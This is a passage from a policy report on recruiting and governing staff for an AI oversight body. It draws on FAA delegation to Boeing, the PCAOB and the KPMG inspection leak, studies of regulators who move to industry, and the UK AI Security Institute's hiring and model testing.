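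The FAA was also at fault. Its guidance let designers assume that a pilot would recognise and respond to a failure within about four seconds, an assumption dating from decades when crews watched the autopilot more closely. The agency also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the international review found both that Boeing withheld information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

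But the agency's own expertise did not always help. FAA managers overruled their specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The House committee called this regulatory capture. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply, but the specialists' complaints fit the documented cases. Hiring more experts would not have fixed this, because managers could have overruled them too.

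The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This counterfactual is plausible, since outside engineers look for weaknesses such as reliance on a single sensor, but they would have needed an accurate description of MCAS and a manager willing to listen.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

The FAA had tried to protect the unit's independence before. A settlement with Boeing that took effect in January 2016 barred the unit's top two officials from advocating for the company. It also required Boeing to pay $12 million, and up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. By comparison, Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. The survey that found widespread pressure came ten months after the settlement took effect.

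Congress went further after the crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020) presents a bill based on the committee's investigation, and Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act gives the FAA the final say over who joins a unit and makes it illegal for managers to interfere with unit members. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour.

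These provisions address the failures on the MAX quite closely, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still affect unit members' pay and furlough ranking. In July 2026 Boeing was still waiting for type certification of the MAX 7, the MAX 10 and the 777X, so there was little service record for judging the new rules on design.

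The best-known accident since the act involved a manufacturing fault. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that the four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. FAA inspectors, rather than Boeing's, had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019, but they did not catch the missing bolts. A final check can easily miss a fault that workers have already covered with interior panels.

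After the accident the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. It then gave Boeing back its authority in stages:

| Date | Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|
| 2019 | FAA withdraws it for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | FAA withdraws it for the 787 |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA take alternate weeks for both models |
| July 2026 | FAA restores it in full for both models |

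The production limit had risen to 47 a month by the summer of 2026.

The FAA based its decision on eight months in which its inspectors and Boeing's issued certificates in alternating weeks, with "comparable production quality findings" from both (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). This was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing them, and two sets of inspectors can agree because both miss the same hidden fault. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, made a better argument, that government inspectors could now concentrate on defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*), when someone might have noticed the missing bolts.

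### Checking delegated work without experts

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff when the international team reviewed it, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. If all 24 had spent 220 working days a year just checking unit members' work, they could have given each of the 1,500 members about three and a half days a year. But the engineers also had to review the items the FAA had kept for itself, across five families of aircraft.

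An overseer in this position can still check whether a form is complete and has the right signature. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of company units had drifted towards this kind of check, often finding paperwork errors instead of safety problems. Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, that audits after certification were unlikely to find an unsafe feature. The unions had an interest in keeping engineering jobs, but the inspector general, who did not, had already found similar weaknesses.

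One of Boeing's calculations shows what a skilled reviewer can add. The chance of a hazardous MCAS failure had to be no higher than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the system's chance of failing by one in 1,000, its figure for how often the plane would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system itself only had to meet a limit of about one in 10,000. The arithmetic was correct, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. A reviewer has to know where such a number comes from to see the problem, and a checklist would not help.

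Engineers keep that kind of knowledge by using it. The international team thought FAA engineers might have lacked the insight to judge the MAX's compliance because they had been so little involved in its certification. If so, delegation can lead to more delegation, because staff who review fewer designs become less able to review them, which gives the agency more reason to delegate the next one.

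The FAA could at least borrow experts when it needed them. According to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the agency decided it needed an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test specialists to evaluate the MCAS redesign. NASA and foreign regulators had kept engineers of their own and had helped with the earlier review, but they became involved only after people had died.

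A new AI overseer would have fewer places to borrow experts from, and no earlier generation of reviewers to train its staff. If it began by letting developers' employees make findings on its behalf, it would start with the weakness that the FAA took decades to develop. Outside evaluators who work on a developer's premises, such as METR's at Anthropic, are at least not employed by the developer. Delegation could still reduce the number of people the overseer has to hire, provided the overseer keeps enough experts to choose what to delegate, repeat some of the work and review new kinds of system themselves. The developers' employees who do the delegated work would also need to be able to contact those experts without going through their own managers.

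## Audit regulation: inspectors hired from accounting firms

Companies listed on American stock markets must hire an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts each year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of those audits. Most of its inspectors trained at accounting firms. Unlike INPO's borrowed reviewers or Boeing's unit members, they have left those firms and now work for the board. An AI overseer that wants experienced staff of its own would have to hire them in much the same way, mostly from the developers.

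### How Congress designed the board

Until 2002 the American accounting profession largely regulated itself, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. Then the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in accounting frauds. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited both and also collapsed.

Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, which created the board. The act became law on 30 July 2002 and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, 90 days to appoint the board's members. The SEC had until late April 2003, 270 days after the act became law, to decide whether the board could do its job.

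That left no time to train inspectors from scratch. Only a handful of firms audited companies the size of a global bank, so nearly everyone who could judge such an audit had trained at one of them. Andersen's collapse put thousands of these people on the job market that same year, but its rivals hired many of them.

The act let the board recruit from the firms but limited accountants' influence on the board itself. Exactly two of the five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. The other three, who can outvote them, must understand financial reporting. If one of the accountants chairs the board, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. All members work full-time, serve at most two five-year terms, and may receive nothing from an accounting firm except a fixed pension.

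An AI body could copy the lay majority, because three suitable board members without industry ties are much easier to find than 36 evaluators without them. But the board can only rule on what the staff report, so a lay majority helps little if an inspector goes easy on a weak audit and never writes it up.

The board is legally a private non-profit corporation, and its employees do not work for the government. Its money comes mainly from an annual levy on public companies and broker-dealers, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, so the audit firms can't punish it by withholding funds. (An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, discussed with the proposals for an industry-funded AI body, tested how much it matters who pays.) However, the SEC has to approve the budget, so the board still depends on political appointees.

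The act also allows salaries "comparable to private sector" pay. From 2009 to 2025, the chair's salary was $672,676 and the other members' was $546,891, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* (2025). CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that these salaries were partly meant to attract people with private accounting experience.

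The board's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, or about $443,000 for each of the 817 people it expected to employ at the end of the year. That includes offices, travel and computers, and is about a third of what Anthropic spends per employee on staff costs alone. But an AI overseer would be far smaller than the audit board. Paying the 36 evaluators from the earlier example at Anthropic's average cost would take about $46 million a year, 13% of the audit board's planned budget for 2027. A levy could raise that much, but the overseer would find it harder to match the chance of a large gain on a developer's shares.

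### Rules about past and future employers

The board wrote its own conflict-of-interest rules, the PCAOB's *Ethics Code*, which took effect in November 2003. They cover both directions of the revolving door, but each has a gap:

| Rule for professional staff | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| For their first 12 months, they stay out of decisions that would materially affect an employer they left within the past five years | After a year, they may judge their former colleagues |
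| They may not hold a financial interest in an accounting firm | They may still receive pensions and other payments for past work |
| While negotiating a job with an audit firm, they disclose it and stay out of matters directly affecting that firm | Sending an application to a group of employers does not count as negotiating |
| For a year after leaving, they may not represent anyone before the board | They may start work at an inspected firm the next day |
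| They must keep the board's information confidential, even after they leave | Somebody has to notice a leak |

The 12-month recusal causes the audit board little difficulty because auditors at every firm follow the same standards, so a former KPMG auditor can understand Deloitte's files without much help. AI developers have no common way of training a model or recording the results, so an evaluator who moved from one developer's systems to another's would have more to learn.

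### The KPMG leak

KPMG is one of the Big Four accounting firms, along with Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY) and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The board found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. The firm recruited people to improve its results, including Brian Sweet, an associate director at the board.

*Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (SEC, 2018) sets out the SEC's allegations about what happened next. While preparing to leave the board, Sweet downloaded confidential inspection material that he thought might help him in his new job. When he arrived at KPMG in 2015, he told his supervisors that he had it and named the firm's clients that the board planned to inspect that year. Cynthia Holder, an inspector still at the board, gave him access to more material and then joined KPMG as well. Jeffrey Wada, another board employee, later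 passed Holder information about planned inspections while he was seeking a job at KPMG.

KPMG had already issued its opinions on these companies' accounts, but it could still change the working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked and found. Senior partners oversaw a programme to review and revise the papers for audits on the list, including those of at least seven banks. The SEC alleged that two of the partners, David Middendorf and Thomas Whittle, told the others not to reveal that they had the board's information.

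An inspection of a few audits is evidence about a firm's other audits only if the firm cannot specially prepare those few. The leak therefore made the board's inspections an unreliable measure of KPMG as a whole, even if the revisions to any one file were small. The leak lasted until February 2017, and KPMG itself uncovered it, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024).

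In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The settlement also covered cheating on internal training exams, some of which an earlier SEC order had required. Auditors had shared answers, and some had lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, at times passing with fewer than a quarter of the answers right. KPMG had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls.

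### Why the convictions did not last

Federal prosecutors charged six people. Four pleaded guilty, including Sweet, who cooperated. Middendorf and Wada went to trial and were found guilty in March 2019. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*.

The fraud charges depended on treating the board's inspection plans as property. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York ruled in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance knowledge of what a regulator intends to do is not government property. Prosecutors then conceded that their evidence against Middendorf and Wada was insufficient, and in December 2023 the court sent the case back for dismissal (King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*). The other four defendants' convictions were also thrown out, the last of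 them Holder's in March 2024. The judge even threw out her conviction for conspiracy to defraud the SEC, a charge that the *Blaszczak* ruling did not affect (Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*).

Other penalties remained. Most of the six lost or gave up their accounting licences. In 2022 the PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved (PCAOB, 2022). The fine was the PCAOB's largest penalty on an individual in a settled case.

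An AI overseer would have similar secrets, such as unpublished test questions or inspection dates. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model on them, much as KPMG revised its files. After *Blaszczak*, lawmakers who want to deter such leaks would do better to create a specific offence than to rely on general fraud law.

### What the board changed

After the leak, the board tightened access to its data, set up an internal ethics tip line and opened an office to manage risks across the organisation. KPMG moved the staff who run its internal inspections out of its audit practice and added independent directors to its governing board.

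The board also tightened its conflict rules by barring senior staff for one year from seeking jobs at the firms they inspect, according to MLex's *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak*. The ban does not appear in the published Ethics Code, whose latest listed amendments date from 2014.

A one-year ban is sensible for audit because the board draws up new inspection plans for the largest firms every year, so someone who waited that long would arrive with an outdated list. But the ban doesn't stop friends still at the board from passing on information, which is how Sweet got his later information. A one-year ban would also work less well for AI evaluations, because knowledge of a secret test stays useful until the overseer replaces the test. An AI body would need to replace the tests a departing evaluator has seen, or at least the most important ones.

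Like any cooling-off period, this one makes it harder to recruit inspectors. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market, so an inspector who specialises in large audits has few other potential employers.

### The board in 2026

The board has come close to abolition since the second Trump administration began. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced four of the five board members in January 2026, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports. The 2002 act had allowed the SEC to remove a member only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010.

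The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. In *PCAOB welcomes new chair, board members amid historic pay cuts* (2026), Thomson Reuters expected the new members to give more weight to the profession's views and to regulate more moderately. The board still had experienced members. George Botic, the member who stayed, had once run its inspections, and one of the new members had been a senior employee there.

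Under pressure from the SEC, the board had already cut the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000, and the other members' by 42%, to about $317,000. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said this brought their pay closer to "the ethos of public service". The cuts saved about $1.3 million, roughly 3% of the reduction in the board's budget between 2025 and 2026. The board also planned to shrink its staff from 864 to 817 during 2026. It has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

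Logothetis wants inspectors to use the firms' own internal assessments to find the riskiest audits, which he thinks could let the board inspect more of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Unless inspectors keep choosing some audits without the firm's help, they could miss problems that the firm has overlooked or played down, as the FAA found with Boeing's safety assessments. Cohn reported in August that the board planned to close the office that represents investors' interests (2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November the board set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Its new five-year strategy directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage.

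The inspection results published in August 2026 are harder to interpret. The usual measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. For the Big Four as a group, this share fell sharply in the latest cycle, and EY's fell most:

| Inspection cycle | Big Four | EY |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

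George Kramer, a lawyer at the board for 12 years, questions these figures in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest fall at 1 in 14,000, and estimates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate between 14% and 17%. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings its inspectors had proposed. A firm can challenge a draft report, and the dates of the four firms' final reports span nine weeks, with EY's last, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier.

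Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps the drafts secret. His odds also rule out only chance in which audits were selected. If the board chose less risky audits in 2025, the rate would have fallen without any interference or improvement. The firms may also have improved, as they had the year before, though it would be surprising if all four had improved so much at once.

The dispute exposed a gap in the recusal rules. Logothetis and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, and so did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on a firm's appeal against an inspection finding. When Kramer wrote in September, neither organisation had said whether these three stayed out of decisions about EY. The code's 12-month recusal applies only to employers a person left within the past five years, and the act requires an accountant who chairs the board to have been out of practice for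 at least five years, so the rule will rarely apply to a chair. A general duty to step aside from apparent conflicts remains, but it relies on people to recognise their own conflicts. Publishing the recusals with each inspection report would take almost no effort and would have answered Kramer's question.

### Studies of overseers who change sides

Economists have two main hypotheses about how the prospect of an industry job affects overseers. They may go easy on firms that might hire them, or they may work harder because a record of tough, competent work shows employers their skill. Both hypotheses predict that many overseers will end up in industry, so counting the moves can't show which is right, and researchers have to look at what overseers did before they left.

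The best evidence that the prospect of private work makes regulators stricter comes from the SEC's trial lawyers. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misstated accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how aggressive the SEC had been by the share of losses it recovered, whether it named the chief executive as a defendant, and whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case. Overall, the results supported the idea that lawyers who hope to move to private practice enforce the law more vigorously, though there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. The sample contains only cases that the SEC took to court, so it can't show whether any lawyers quietly argued for dropping a case.

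Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They used publicly posted CVs to follow tens of thousands of people, and compared moves into and out of regulation with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and moves into regulation rose even more. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should have left when enforcement was light.

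The study's preferred explanation is "regulatory schooling", in which people join a regulator to learn the rules and banks later pay for that knowledge. This is less worrying than a trade of favours, but it gives regulators a reason to like complicated rules. The evidence is also indirect, because statewide totals could hide a few lenient examiners, including any who work full-time inside a large bank.

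Credit-rating analysts provide a much closer look at individual decisions. Analysts at rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and some later go to work for a company they rated. For *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared the departing analyst's rating of the future employer with another agency's rating of the same company:

Inflation = change in the analyst's rating − change in the other agency's rating

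If an analyst raises a company's rating by two steps in the period before joining it, while another agency raises it by one, the estimated inflation is one step (these numbers are invented). Comparing the two agencies accounts for real changes in the company's finances, which would affect both ratings. The study found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but found no sign that they inflated those of other companies they covered, which is hard to explain by general leniency.

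Tabakovic and Wollmann found leniency among patent examiners as well, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Many examiners leave the US Patent and Trademark Office for law firms that file patent applications. Before leaving, they granted over 10% more patents to the firms that later hired them, and they showed much of the same leniency to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The resulting patents also received fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker applications and not just joining firms with better clients.

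These results fit together better if one asks what the future employer gains from a lenient decision:

| Overseer | Typical next employer | What the employer gains from leniency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyer | Law firm | Usually little, unless it is defending that case | Mostly rigour |
| Bank regulator | Bank | Lighter supervision | No sign of leniency in the totals |
| Credit-rating analyst | Company the analyst rates | Cheaper borrowing | Leniency |
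| Patent examiner | Law firm that files applications | More patents for its clients | Leniency |

A law firm that hires a former SEC lawyer wants someone who knows how the SEC builds a strong case, while a company that hires its own rating analyst has already benefited from the rating. The bank study fits this pattern least well, but it also provides the least evidence about individual decisions.

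### What this means for AI evaluators

An AI evaluator's position is most like the rating analyst's. The evaluator's most likely private employers are the developers under examination, there are few of them, and each would gain directly from a favourable report. Evaluators could most easily be lenient on matters of judgement, such as whether to call a weakness serious or whether a safeguard is good enough to permit a release.

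But developers also hire people who are good at finding flaws, and an evaluator who discovers a dangerous one gains a reputation. An evaluator hoping to be hired might therefore search hard for problems but understate how serious they are. Nobody has measured this in AI. An overseer could reduce this risk by letting evaluators publish their technical findings while colleagues with no plans to leave judge how serious the problems are.

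The two studies that found leniency also suggest that the usual recusal rules start too late. The audit board's staff must step aside once they have a job interview, but the patent examiners were already generous to firms that never hired them. A longer cooling-off period would remove more of the temptation but shrink the pool of recruits. An AI overseer could also check decisions afterwards, as American law requires of rating agencies, which must review an analyst's recent ratings of a company when the analyst goes to work there. The overseer would learn more from these reviews if a second team had independently assessed some of the same models. It could not rely on statistics alone, because a body examining six developers would make too few decisions for an average to mean much.

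All four studies mainly concern people leaving an overseer, whereas a new AI body must first worry about the people joining it. They offer little evidence on whether a recruit from a developer is lenient with former colleagues. Only the bank study follows arrivals closely. Its most useful finding for a new body is that regulators left for the private sector in greater numbers during booms, and that their stays grew shorter over the years, especially among the better educated.

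## The UK AI Security Institute

The studies of auditors and regulators mostly follow people who leave an overseer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers some evidence about people who join one, because it has recruited from AI developers since 2023. It tests frontier models, often before release, and reports its findings to the government and the developers, but it can't order a developer to do anything.

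### From one researcher to a hundred

The institute began with the prime minister's backing. In 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalled them saying that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report. The government put an initial £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June 2023 it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. AI companies had already promised the taskforce early access to their models.

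The taskforce belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants. One of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher who had paused a PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by his research team's total years of experience in frontier AI. The renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that the total had risen from 3 years to more than 50 in 11 weeks, and by the end of October it was 150. A few veterans can raise such a total quickly, and years at a university count the same as years at a developer.

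Staff numbers grew more slowly. The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, more than 30 in May 2024 and about 100 two years later. It therefore took roughly a year to get close to the 36 evaluators that the hypothetical overseer needed. An undated AISI job advertisement, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, gives the total staff as around 250, including experienced civil servants.

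While it was short of staff, the taskforce relied on outside groups. Its first partners included ARC Evals, which later became METR, and the security firm Trail of Bits. It had 11 partners by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024.

The institute's senior recruits came from academia and from AI developers. Yarin Gal joined from Oxford as research director and kept his university post. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on governance, and later became chief technology officer. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Chris Summerfield and Geoffrey Irving were joining. Summerfield was an Oxford neuroscientist who had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days, and Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The previous summer, a potential recruit had told Hogarth that he might never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving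 is now the institute's chief scientist. In Schons and colleagues' trial, even the good consultancies wanted a senior researcher of this kind to direct their work.

Others came from national security. The head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, sat on the taskforce's first advisory board. GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became the institute's interim director in 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. To some extent, the institute drew on GCHQ for people as INPO drew on the nuclear navy.

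The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. It now has priority use of public supercomputers and, according to AISI, £66 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spent on staff in five days in the third quarter of 2026. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

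### Exceptions to civil-service hiring and pay

British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in a fair and open competition, but AI researchers expect a faster process. In their field, people usually start a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

The law lets the Commission, which regulates civil-service recruitment, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 the institute asked for help, and the Commission tried out "class approvals". Before a department knows whom it will hire, a class approval gives it permission to fill a certain type of post without open competition. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had appointed. The Commission also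 publishes the names of the most senior recruits. It was satisfied enough to raise the institute's allowance and offer class approvals to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people who joined the institute this way between April and October 2025, including its heads of testing and alignment. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments. A fixed term may attract someone who wants to serve temporarily before returning to research, and it keeps the institute's knowledge of the companies up to date. But unless the institute extends the appointment, the recruit has to start thinking about the next job within about a year, and may then face the same temptation as the credit-rating analysts.

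Because the field is so small, hiring quickly also risks recruiting staff who are close to the people whose models they test. In October 2023, Hogarth noted gratefully that researchers at AI companies had been telling people in their networks to join the taskforce. Technical interviews can show that someone recruited this way is good at the job, but they don't reduce that person's ties to the companies' researchers.

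The first adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. Most offers now fall between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI's *Expression of Interest* splits this pay into a base salary and a "technical allowance", which are £74,605 and £70,395 at the top level. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary alone.

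The best-paid researchers below the senior leaders therefore cost about £167,000 a year in salary and pension, less than a fifth of Anthropic's average cost per employee. AISI's *Research Director*, another advertisement, gives the same £145,000 maximum for senior technical staff but adds that the institute would consider paying the research director more.

### Why insiders accepted less

In DSIT's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), his second progress report, Hogarth wrote that the hardest part of his job was persuading leading researchers to join the government. He wrote that the taskforce could not compete on pay but could "compete on mission".

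Irving's *Why I joined AISI* gives the most detailed account of how that appeal worked. He joined in April 2024, after about a decade in machine learning, for two main reasons. He thought many ways of making AI safe could work if researchers had enough time, but that progress on them was too slow compared with progress in AI itself. He also thought companies were under constant market pressure to put speed first, and that a government could bring the risks into the open and help companies coordinate on safer choices.

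His other reason was that he thought he would make the most difference at the institute. Safety work of every kind was short of people, but he thought the shortage was worst in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one told him to choose the institute.

Safety research inside a developer can speed up AI as well as make it safer. Irving accepted that the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but he found that argument uncomfortable to live with every day, and he also describes his relief at no longer having to.

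The institute published this essay to attract applicants, and Irving does not discuss his pay in it. Still, other recruits made similar choices. The Star reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages and that some called their time in government a "tour of duty". If this is typical, the institute gets the insiders who worry most about the race between developers, and few of those who care mainly about money. Such recruits are less likely to go easy on a developer in exchange for a later job, but they can still think highly of their former colleagues. Irving writes that most employees and leaders at the developers mean well. That may be true, but an evaluator from outside the industry might have been slower to accept it.

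The institute's mission may also help more with recruiting staff than with keeping them. In 2026 it advertised for someone to work on pay and retention, which it described as top priorities for its director and chief technology officer.

### Shareholdings, recusal and later jobs

Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies his taskforce would test. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the agreement he made when he became chair:

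- He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two other companies that fell within the taskforce's work, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that did not.
- The sale price was the value in June 2023, when he took the job, whatever the shares were worth when he actually sold them.
- He kept a holding in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from it.
- He stays out of purchasing decisions that involve companies in which he has a financial interest, and may not pass on confidential information.

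The price rule stopped Hogarth from profiting from a slow sale while he was making decisions that affected the company. It was also expensive for him. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion. A hypothetical £10,000 stake at the first valuation would be worth £2.25 million at the second, before allowing for new shares issued in between. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth said.

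He also remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital fund, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. The agreement makes an exception for small passive holdings through a collective fund. A complete ban on outside work would have been hard to justify, because Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists his commitment as chair in 2025 as only 10 days a year.

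At first outsiders could not check any of this in detail. When a House of Lords committee asked about Hogarth's conflicts in September 2023, the department's top official declined to publish the agreement because it was commercially sensitive, and gave the committee a general summary instead (Munby, 2023). By February 2025 the department had published the main terms, apparently without harming anyone.

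The published rules for other staff are much vaguer. The taskforce promised in its first report that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy, and that its standard "business appointment rules", which can delay a move or attach conditions to it, would apply to people who left. Neither that report nor Munby's letter sets a period, like the 12-month recusal at the American audit board, during which recruits must keep away from a former employer's models. A strict recusal rule would be awkward for the institute because it would keep Irving, its chief scientist, away from the models of both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

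### Where people went next

The best-known departures do not show a rush back to the developers:

| Person | Role | Background | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Helped plan the first research | Cambridge | Returned to academia and advocacy |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director | Humane Intelligence, a testing organisation | Returned to other projects |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Prime minister's office | Promoted within the department |
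| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | Vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Start-up investor | Anthropic |

Leung gave up her full-time posts in September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

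The table covers prominent people and leaves out the researchers on two-year terms, whose later jobs would be better evidence. The first of the 24-month appointments from 2025 do not end until 2027.

Clifford's move caused the most trouble. He had helped build the taskforce and later advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took a full-time job at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. She described the new job as a global lobbying role and asked whether any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* reports that Clifford resigned from ARIA days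 after announcing his move.

Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, and he was an adviser to the taskforce, not one of its testers. But the government had initially agreed that he could hold both jobs, and the outcome changed only because of public criticism. Officials would find it harder to notice a similar conflict in a junior evaluator who gets no press coverage.

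### How good the testing is

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its results six days later.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it finished 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute pointed out that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result did not show that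 Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a second simulation.

This was skilled work, and the institute could do it quickly because it had been building increasingly difficult cybersecurity tests since 2023. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, described the work as an independent analysis that supported Anthropic's claims. The analysis was useful to outsiders, who otherwise had only the developer's word. It is weaker evidence that the institute would stand up to Anthropic, because an evaluator eager to please the company would have reached the same conclusion.

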